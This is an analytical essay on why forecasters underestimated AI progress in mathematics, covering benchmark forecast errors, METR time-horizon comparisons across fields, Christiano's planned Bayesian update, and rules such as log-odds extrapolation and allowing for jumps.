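Many of the written rationales assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. In the 2025 interview, Wei said Millennium problems were "still very far away" when asked whether AI would be solving them a year later. Wei measured difficulty by the time someone good at mathematics would need: a couple of seconds for a schoolchild's arithmetic problem, an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, about 1,500 hours for a research problem, and perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands of hours for a Millennium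 problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a little over a year after the interview.

Wei's estimate of 100,000 to 300,000 hours was fairly good, if an agent-hour is at all comparable to an hour of human thought, because the 880,000 agent-hours are not far above the top of that range. But 10,000 agents can work that many hours in less than four days. Wei's own figures also implied faster progress than "very far away" suggests. By Wei's account, AI had gone from problems that take seconds to problems that take an hour and a half in about two years. If the time had kept multiplying at that rate, AI would have reached problems in Wei's range in about three more years.

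Confusing the two kinds of difficulty can make forecasts too high as well as too low. It led the Epoch AI analyst who relied on FrontierMath's difficulty levels to expect too high a score in 2025. When people reasoned about the hardest problems, however, it led them to underestimate AI progress.

Outdated forecasts increase errors that have another cause. Some Metaculus users had probably not updated their dates for the Riemann hypothesis, and a reader of Steinhardt's review wondered whether old entries had also pulled down Hypermind's 2023 forecasts. Old forecasts underestimate progress only if it has since been faster than forecasters expected, and they are too optimistic if it has been slower.

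Companies kept some of the relevant results private. A participant in both Hypermind and the 2022 tournament said they had stayed out of the question on GPT-4's MMLU score because they had known the score many months before the public did. Secrecy clearly made some forecasts worse, and nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis. But Wei and a colleague had also thought olympiad gold unlikely while working at OpenAI, so access to private results didn't guarantee a better forecast.

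Finally, forecasters may have underrated how much effort companies would make. Lifland gave this as a reason for not anticipating Minerva, and Steinhardt's more accurate forecast a year later included an estimate of how often laboratories would publish relevant work. Before the 2025 olympiad, traders also had to consider the possibility that no company would try. One commenter thought the silence about new attempts had helped push the price down. A major effort need not involve many people, since OpenAI's small olympiad team could use infrastructure that much larger teams had built.

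### One method or a habit

The table lists the main results alongside their technical causes. The last column shows how the forecasts did, which helps test the usual explanation against cases where people were not surprised.

| Result | Verifiable rewards | Test-time compute | Pretraining and data | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | No | Voting | Mathematical text was the main cause | Far too low |
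| MATH, 2023 | One simple round | Voting | About 10 of 18 points | Best forecasts slightly high |
| MMLU, 2023 | No clear role | No | Main cause | Hypermind far too low, Steinhardt close |
| Olympiad silver level, 2024 | Yes, with Lean | Up to three days | Role unclear | Traders surprised |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Little change | Far too low before the announcement |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Yes, and methods beyond them | Long reasoning, parallel agents | Probably little change | Low in 2022, near even just before |
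| Open problems, 2026 | Probably | Long runs, sometimes thousands of agents | Large improvement | Mostly far too low |

Test-time compute comes closest to a single technical cause, since it contributed to every mathematical result in the table. But it was also used in 2023, when the best forecasts for MATH were slightly too high, and it played no part in the MMLU result that Hypermind missed. Verifiable rewards are a weaker candidate because they weren't involved in the first and best-known miss.

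A better explanation is that forecasters tended to count only the improvements already reflected in the best score. They left out ones that nobody had yet invented, such as training a model to write reliable proofs in English, and gave too little weight to known ones that developers had not yet fully applied, such as longer reasoning after o1. Steinhardt drew a similar lesson from 2023, noting that companies may not report all their improvements and that nobody may have used some obvious ones yet.

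Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel support this over the explanation that forecasters only overlooked reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Forecasters who had made only that mistake could have corrected it by August 2025, yet most of the panel's FrontierMath forecasts were still far too low.

This explanation has its own weakness. Every jump comes from some improvement, so after any miss it is easy to say that forecasters left something out. If the explanation is right, though, people who deliberately allow for unlisted improvements should make less one-sided errors. Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 is a good example, but only one. The claim also doesn't greatly increase the number of independent surprises. If 2022, 2023, the reasoning models of 2024–2025 and the results of 2026 each count once, three of the four were faster than forecast. As with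 the four Hypermind benchmarks, the size of the misses is better evidence than their direction.

Leaving things out of a forecast need not produce underestimates in every field, because people leave out obstacles as well as improvements. Simon and Newell knew how their first theorem-proving program worked but did not foresee most of the obstacles that would stop its successors. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for direct air capture were probably too high for a similar reason. In AI mathematics since 2021, the things forecasters left out have mostly been improvements.

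## Whether mathematics is a guide to other fields

Forecasters who were badly wrong about AI in mathematics could still be right about AI in medicine or business. Mathematics suits current AI training methods, so fast progress there may not carry over to fields that suit them less. Some people think the same training will work on any task where a computer can test the results. If so, the errors in mathematics suggest that forecasters may be underestimating AI progress in many other fields too.

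Whether AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in other fields is a separate question from whether forecasts have been worse there, and each needs its own evidence. Forecasters can predict fast progress accurately if it follows a steady trend, and they can overestimate slow progress if they expect a breakthrough that never comes.

### What sets mathematics apart

Because a program can check an answer or a Lean proof, developers can reward a model for correct work at little cost. They can also generate millions of practice problems, as DeepSeek did for its prover. The work requires no laboratory or machinery, so a model can attempt a problem a thousand times overnight, and it is almost always clear whether an attempt succeeded.

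By contrast, a drug trial takes years and costs a great deal, and the result may still be ambiguous. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

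Many kinds of work share some of the advantages of mathematics. Software shares most of them, since one program can test another. Everyday tasks on the web, such as ordering a meal, come without practice material, but companies can build it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes firms that copy well-known websites so that models can practise on them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred copies would cost about $4 million, less than half of what OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Mathematics had an early advantage over tasks like these, but that advantage probably won't last.

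The advantages also vary within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI before AI had solved any famous open problem, Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who bet against AI-written papers, said models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could explore a problem by writing code. He thought they were not very good at algebraic geometry and number theory, where they seemed to look for something close to the problem in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning. He guessed that developers had more training data for inequalities and could easily generate more. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, so at least one of these weaknesses did not last.

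Litt did not think mathematics was special. He thought the main obstacle to automating mathematical research, as with any other job, was that models could not carry out tasks that take a person six months. He expected models to start doing good mathematical research at about the time they could manage six-month software projects.

### The argument that the methods extend

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods should generalise well beyond mathematics and make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He added that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Weapons need about 90%, so this uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same process might soon make something that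 is.

Yudkowsky also addressed the suspicion that AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. He wrote that people had for three decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could say the example had been chosen to fit the result. This is a good answer to the suspicion about mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect similar progress in other testable fields, because the chosen warning sign was itself a mathematical problem.

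The systems that did the mathematics are better evidence of generality. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the model that won olympiad gold in 2025 as "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system". A reader quotes his statement in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The result would have been easier to dismiss as irrelevant to other work if a specialised prover had won the medal. But a general-purpose model can still owe its mathematical skill to training on mathematics, and Altman had a commercial reason to present the result as progress towards general intelligence.

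The two sides agree that AI improves fastest where people can test the results, but they disagree about how much valuable work is testable and whether skill at testable tasks carries over to the rest. In AI research, for example, it is hard to separate testable work from the rest. A researcher can test whether a new training method improves a model, but a realistic test may use a lot of computing, and no quick test can show whether a line of research deserves two years of effort.

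### Progress in other fields

METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, compares fields by the length of the tasks that AI can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. Apart from a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions, METR models the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

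where h is the horizon and β describes how quickly longer tasks become harder. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. A system with a horizon of one hour would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method, with some changes, to nine existing benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. AIME is a US school contest, and its "mock" version imitates the real papers.

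| Type of task | Horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 50–200 minutes or more | about 3 months | 16 times |
| METR's software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | 8 times |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar to software | similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not comparable | about 20 months | 1.5 times |

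Contest mathematics was among the fastest-moving fields, but software and science questions were moving at similar speeds. Computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which at four months each amounts to a lag of just under two years, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. According to Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, so the lag was more a delay than a lasting barrier.

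Driving fits the view that mathematics is special. A car operates in the physical world, where practice is slow and errors are dangerous, and Tesla's system improved much more slowly than anything else METR examined. However, it is only one company's product, and METR had to use an entirely different method to assess it.

The figures for mathematics are also rough. A METR researcher who had taken the AIME four times estimated how long each question should take by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. The choice of fields is a more basic problem. As METR points out, benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from these benchmarks. Mathematics would be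 most likely to look exceptional next to such jobs, so the comparison probably understates how unusual it is.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that horizons for all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks that employee's background knowledge.

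Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In early 2025, computer-use systems had horizons of around two minutes. If the same relationship holds for their tasks, they were about to enter the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, which may explain some of their rapid growth.

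The gap in level is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's software tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors of that size in opposite directions in two fields could create an apparent gap of about a factor of five, far less than a factor of 40.

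### Judgement and AI research

In November 2026 METR extended its measurements to tasks that depend more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

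This supports the view that AI is weaker where nobody can check the work automatically, but it does not show that progress in those areas is slower. Computer use was far behind mathematics in early 2025 and then improved quickly. Results from two tasks at one date are not enough to predict whether judgement will improve as quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said that researchers need to do much more work for a fuller understanding.

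OpenAI published success rates for several kinds of research work two days earlier, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures are estimates of how often its agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
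| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | March / October 2026 | 23% / 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | March / October 2026 | 13% / 35% |

The 54-point gap between the first two rows does not match the division between testable and untestable work. Engineers can test fairly easily whether code for running a model works and how fast it is, yet the agents usually failed to write it unaided. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which seems to require more judgement. The two rates do not compare tasks of equal length, so the coding tasks may have been longer or harder. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that testability alone determines what AI can do.

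The increases between March and October look impressive, particularly for the longer tasks, but they may not be due to better agents alone. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

Models can also be poor at parts of AI research and still speed it up overall. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI is already helping to make better AI, as Yudkowsky expected. That would not mean models can do all the work, since a team can go faster when an agent writes most of its code, even if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

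### Forecast errors in other fields

The Metaculus tournament Open Philanthropy funded included four kinds of question about AI: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain this.

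Forecasters seem to underestimate AI's scores on benchmarks in general, including those unrelated to mathematics. Records on text and image benchmarks were among the biggest surprises. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave the MMLU outcome an even lower probability than the MATH outcome.

The overestimates are harder to interpret. One of the computing questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Some of the leading machines had none of the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. A forecaster could therefore have overestimated both without being wrong about AI itself. Prieto also notes that most of the questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

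The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a more recent comparison. The last column of the table gives the errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). An increase of one unit raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%, so each percentage point counts for more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

| Benchmark | Field | Median forecast | Best score | Error in log-odds |
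|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| Cybench | Computer security | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |

Mathematics ranks as the best-forecast field only because of when people answered. The median forecast from before the o3 announcement was off by +1.8, a larger error than any in the table, and the later median was off by −0.4. The other three rows combine early and late forecasts, so the comparison is not quite like for like, but it shows how easily the ranking of fields could change.

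Many respondents gave low Cybench forecasts because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a security test, since such scores would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. They may have been right about the incentive, but it did not keep the highest reported score low. A mistake about what companies will publish could occur in any field.

The survey also asked about AI's effects outside benchmarks, and there the errors went in both directions. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had tripled the correct figure, which was at the upper end of the growth rates many of them used, they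 would have reached only $19.2 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

Respondents also underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance to the increase, which did happen. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people with little training. A 30% forecast is not a large error, and OpenAI sets the rating itself, but the rating concerns a field where knowledge has no effect until people put it into practice.

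Forecasts of models' time horizons, the length of software tasks they can complete, have also erred in both directions. Knowing that a field is easy to verify did not tell forecasters how fast it would progress. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily verified programming tasks. Those arguments might have implied a horizon of eight hours by then, but horizons were doubling about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than the historical 210 days. Models passed eight hours about half a year later.

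Soon afterwards, a forecast based on the trend looked too slow. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and by that estimate 1.3 of them had already happened. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, so in March the forecast looked doubtful but was not yet wrong.

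Forecasts of wider economic effects have been more accurate, if Todd is right about the expert panel's record on employment and output. But the panel expected no large change, which is usually a safe forecast over a year or two.

Forecasting errors on mathematics benchmarks resemble those on other AI benchmarks, while forecasts about money, attention and employment have no consistent bias. The errors on open mathematical problems, some of them by decades, have no close counterpart elsewhere, perhaps partly because few other fields have a list of famous unsolved questions whose answers a computer can check. If medicine had such a list, we could find out whether forecasters were equally wrong about it.

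### Solving and understanding

All these comparisons assume that solving problems is a fair measure of mathematical ability. Litt argued in the Epoch AI interview that the same problem can test different things in a person and in a model. Mathematicians know only a small part of the literature, so they often have to notice that an intermediate result might be true and useful, and then prove it or look it up, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has memorised the literature may already know the result. Litt thought that a person who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models of the time clearly were not.

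Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, offered some evidence from FrontierMath, which rates each problem on the background knowledge it requires, the length and difficulty of the calculation, and the creativity of the solution. A version of Gemini did worse on problems that needed more background or more calculation, but the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. This supports Litt's claim that problems meant to test creativity in people did not test it in models. It fits less well with the idea that the models already knew everything they needed, because they still scored lower on problems that required obscure background knowledge.

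If Litt is right, AI can score high on FrontierMath before it can match a good researcher. Forecasters who assume the two will happen together will either predict the high score too late or, once they see it, conclude too early that AI can match a good researcher. Litt avoided the first mistake. He predicted that any benchmark made of tasks a person can do in a few hours would soon be saturated, and FrontierMath nearly was by September 2026.

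He also thought mathematical ability consists of many abilities that vary separately. He said that some mathematicians are better than him overall, but that he proves theorems they probably could not. A model might similarly be excellent at some problems and bad at others, which makes it hard to say when AI has overtaken people. Litt had bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by early 2030 AI would not be able to regularly produce papers worthy of a top journal by itself for about $100,000 each. By the time of the interview, he considered this a very poor proxy for AI being better than people at mathematics, because leading mathematicians already produce such papers more cheaply than he does without making him redundant.

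The October 2026 results fit this pattern of uneven ability. OpenAI's model fully solved around 6% of the open problems it attempted, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A forecaster who knew only about those successes could easily have overestimated the model's chances on the other 94%.

Litt's own forecasts did badly. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, and did not expect AI to solve any Millennium problem by itself in that time. He believed the gap between an olympiad problem and high-quality research was larger than some people thought. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against that belief, but weaker evidence against his argument about benchmarks, because that argument concerned what a score measures rather than how soon AI would do research.

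Litt listed some things that would impress him more than a high score, such as a fruitful new definition or a technique with no clear precursor in the literature. Levent Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives some evidence on this. Litt had expected a proof to imitate André Weil's proof of an analogous statement about curves, whose steps do not make sense for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for the same analogous statement. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work towards the right generalisation, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude proposed a chain of constructions whose length grew with the square root of the size of the problem. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

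On this account, Claude did much more than find a known result. But Alpöge chose the line of attack, and he was describing a success with his employer's model. Litt suggested a better test of whether a proof contains a new idea, which is to wait five years and count the other results people have proved with it.

Even a proof with new ideas may not give mathematicians the understanding they want. Litt said he saw his job as trying to understand things rather than proving them, and that a proof is a way to test whether he has succeeded. A proof in 17 million lines of Lean shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but people who want to know why still have to study the argument, which Alpöge expects them to simplify greatly. Litt thought that even a model better than him in every respect would help him only a little to understand mathematics, since intuition is very hard to pass on in writing.

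AI's record in mathematics is useful evidence about how quickly it can improve at solving problems in fields where a working solution is enough. A company that wants a better battery, for example, may be satisfied with a design that works even if nobody fully understands it. The record is weaker evidence about when AI will take over work whose main purpose is to give people understanding.

### Christiano's planned update

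Paul Christiano estimated how much an AI success in mathematics would change his forecast for AI in general. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written three years before an AI system won olympiad gold, he said that such a win by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so

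likelihood ratio = (2/3) / (1/3) = 2

Christiano thus assumed that an early gold medal was twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it does not. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, the implied probabilities are 12.8% in the first case and 6.4% in the second, though he did not state them. They also imply that he should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7% if no AI had won gold by 2025. That change is smaller than the one a gold medal would have justified, because he already thought gold was unlikely.

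A ratio of 2 is fairly modest. The table shows what other ratios would have done to the same starting probability.

| Likelihood ratio | Transformative AI by 2040, after a gold medal |
|---|---|
| 1 (the medal is irrelevant) | 25% |
| 1.2 | 29% |
| 2 (Christiano) | 40% |
| 4 | 57% |

Someone who thinks that transformative AI depends mainly on robots or good judgement would choose a ratio close to 1, because a system could win the medal without either. A higher ratio makes sense if transformative AI depends mainly on automating AI research and that research is mostly testable. The choice therefore depends on how far one thinks success in mathematics extends to other fields. METR's comparison found that AI was improving at similar rates in mathematics and software, which supports a ratio above 1, but the comparison is not precise enough to distinguish 2 from 4.

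General-purpose language models won the medal, which is a reason to raise the ratio. The lucky theorem prover that Christiano had expected would have revealed little about AI in general, and he had warned that the wager was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he had also said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems. This happened, so by his own terms the new probability should have been somewhat below 40%.

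Christiano also planned to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt increase in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that AI progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. He added that losing would indicate that his error bars were too narrow. That lesson is about the forecaster rather than AI, so it applies to other fields even if mathematics turns out to be unusually easy for machines.

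Later successes should not be treated as independent evidence, because the olympiad medal, the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof all relied on similar language models and training methods. Multiplying a likelihood ratio of 2 for each would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 73%, but this is valid only if the three events are independent once we know whether transformative AI will arrive by then. A forecaster who has already raised the probability because of the medal should ask how much more likely the later results were, given that medal, if transformative AI arrives by 2040 than if it does not.

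## Which forecasting rules would have done better

After a large miss, it is easy to think of a rule that would have prevented it. To find out whether the rule is any good, we have to test it on other cases, including ones where forecasters did well.

### Extrapolating in log-odds

Benchmark scores usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the maximum. A curve of this shape is closer to a straight line on the log-odds scale, so a forecaster can convert two past scores into log-odds, extend the line through them, and convert the result back into a percentage.

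The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later. In log-odds, that is a rise of 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Nine more months at that pace would add 2.64, bringing the log-odds to 2.26 and the score to about 91%. A straight line through the two percentages would give about 70%. The actual best score in September 2026 was 94%.

Todd says forecasts were too low partly because forecasters misread small early gains. Todd had thought a rise from 2% to 4% was similar to one from 10% to 12%, but it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.81.

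The choice of starting score mattered at least as much as the choice of scale. OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% by the end of December 2024, or to 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, so a forecaster could reasonably have measured the year's progress from o3's score.

| Score used for the end of 2024 | Straight line | Log-odds line |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7% (o3, tested by Epoch AI) | 57% | 61% |
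| 24% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | 53% | 55% |

With the 2% start, changing the scale moves the forecast by 21 points. On the log-odds scale, changing the start from 2% to 24% moves it by 36 points. Forecasters can't tell from this arithmetic whether to count o3's jump as part of a normal year, by starting from 2%, or as a one-off, by starting from 24%.

Differences in how models are tested add to the uncertainty. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini solved 11% of the problems in Epoch AI's test and over 32% in OpenAI's. That gap is at least 1.34 in log-odds, which is more than the gain over all of 2025 (0.78 if we start from o3's 24%).

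### Two versions of one benchmark

The close match between 91% and 94% is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between the two dates. OpenAI reported a record 40.3% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists the same model at 67% on the corrected version.

These two scores are consistent if models could get almost no credit on the 42% of problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, since 67% of the other 58% is 39%. The old version would then have had a practical maximum of about 60%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model scored 50%, already close to that maximum. A forecaster who knew about this maximum and started from o3's 24% would have projected a score of 83% of the maximum by September 2026, rather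 than 55%. Faulty problems may therefore explain much of the error in the table's last row.

Scores on the corrected version allow a cleaner test. An OpenAI model from October 2025 scores 56% on it, and GPT-5.2 scores 67%. Extending that rise to early September 2026 gives 93% if the trend is linear in log-odds, and an impossible 112% if it is linear in percentage points. This is a good result for log-odds, but nobody could have made the forecast in December 2025 because the corrected scores did not exist yet.

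On Tier 4, the hardest problems, a small change in one score can greatly change a forecast based on only two. The October model solved about 8 of the 41 private problems and GPT-5.2 about 13. Extending a line through those two results to September 2026 gives 87% in log-odds and 82% in plain percentages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. If the October model had solved two more problems, the log-odds forecast would have dropped to 67%.

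OpenAI's access to many of the problems could also have raised its scores, but there is no clear sign that it did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Log-odds did less well on MATH and PutnamBench:

| Record extended | Forecast date | Straight line | Log-odds line | Result |
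|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 to June 2022 | June 2023 | 85% | 89% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2022 to June 2023 | January 2025 | 99% | 89% | 94.8% |
| PutnamBench, July 2024 to March 2025 | December 2025 | 2% | 11% | 95% |

In the first row, both lines continue the pace of Minerva's jump and are much too high. In the last row, both are far too low because the method of proving theorems changed. Log-odds are still the better default because they give small early gains their proper weight and keep forecasts below 100%, but they don't help a forecaster guess when the pace will change.

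### Allowing for jumps

One way to handle changes of pace is to forecast the trend and then add a chance that a breakthrough interrupts it. If the chance of a breakthrough is 15% a year, the chance of at least one in three years is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

The forecaster also needs to estimate the size of the jump. Scores on LAMBADA, Owain Evans's example of fast progress on a language benchmark, rose by 2.5 in log-odds in the first year, a figure forecasters could have looked up in 2021. Minerva later raised the MATH record by 2.6, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record by 2.7.

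Suppose the trend for some benchmark implies a median score of 30% in three years, with a 90% interval from 14% to 53%. The table shows what happens if we add a 39% chance of a single jump of 2.5. (The calculation assumes a bell curve in log-odds.)

| | Trend only | Trend with a possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 14% | 16% |
| Median | 30% | 42% |
| 95th percentile | 53% | 91% |
| Chance of a score above 70% | 0.2% | 35% |

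The median rises by 12 points and the 95th percentile by 38. Anyone who published only the median would hide most of the change.

Over shorter periods the median hardly moves. The Hypermind contest ended in September 2021, nine months before the first deadline. At 15% a year, the chance of a jump in that time was about 11%. Adding this possibility to the crowd's median of 12.7% would have put the probability of a result as high as Minerva's at almost 10%, whereas the crowd put it at less than 5%. The median would still have been far too low, but the result would have been only moderately surprising.

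The 15% is only an assumption. MATH, FrontierMath and PutnamBench each had at least one jump of this size before saturating, over a combined period of about seven years. That suggests one jump every two or three years per benchmark. But these benchmarks are well known partly because their scores jumped, so the rate for all benchmarks is probably lower.

Allowing for jumps lowers a forecaster's score only slightly in years without one. On the log score, a forecaster who assigns a jump a 15% chance each year scores 0.15 lower in a year without a jump than one who assigns 1%, and 2.7 higher in a year with a jump. The 15% forecast scores better in the long run if jumps come more often than about one year in 19.

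### Simple algorithms

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

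This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and either algorithm will do well on those. In AI mathematics, the no-change algorithm would have been one of the worst forecasting methods available, since it would have kept predicting a MATH score of 50.3% from the summer of 2022 onwards. Before Minerva, the trend algorithm would have been just as bad, because published scores had not risen.

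The result supports starting from the trend and departing from it only for a definite reason. Many of the AI Digest respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench, a computer security benchmark, had not extended the trend and said only that the problems seemed hard. Others forgot to check what scores were possible, so some forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, were above the theoretical maximum.

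### Improvements that nobody has listed

Another approach is to list the improvements that developers might make, estimate the chance and size of each, and add an allowance for improvements not on the list. Steinhardt combined such a list with the past trend to forecast the 2023 MATH score, and his forecast was nearly right.

Steinhardt's later breakdown of that year's gain gives a rough idea of how large the "other" term should be. Improvements Steinhardt had considered contributed about nine points, and those forgotten or not foreseen contributed about ten. If this single case is typical, forecasters should expect unlisted improvements to add about as much as listed ones.

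Someone who extrapolates a trend shouldn't add the "other" term to it, because past scores already reflect improvements that nobody foresaw. The list is more useful for making a separate estimate to compare with the trend. It should also include things that could go wrong, such as a year in which no laboratory publishes a relevant result.

### Fresh forecasts

Planned Obsolescence published forecasts in January 2026 that needed revision by March, so an annual update is too slow. Forecasters also need current information. The organisers of the AI Digest survey updated their reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents seem to have based their programming forecasts on a best score of 55% when the reported record was already 71.7%.

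A scoring rule can reward updating without letting forecasters hide an early mistake. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance for nine months and then 60% for three gets a Brier score of 0.76 if it happens, much closer to the 0.96 for holding at 2% all year than to the 0.16 for holding at 60%.

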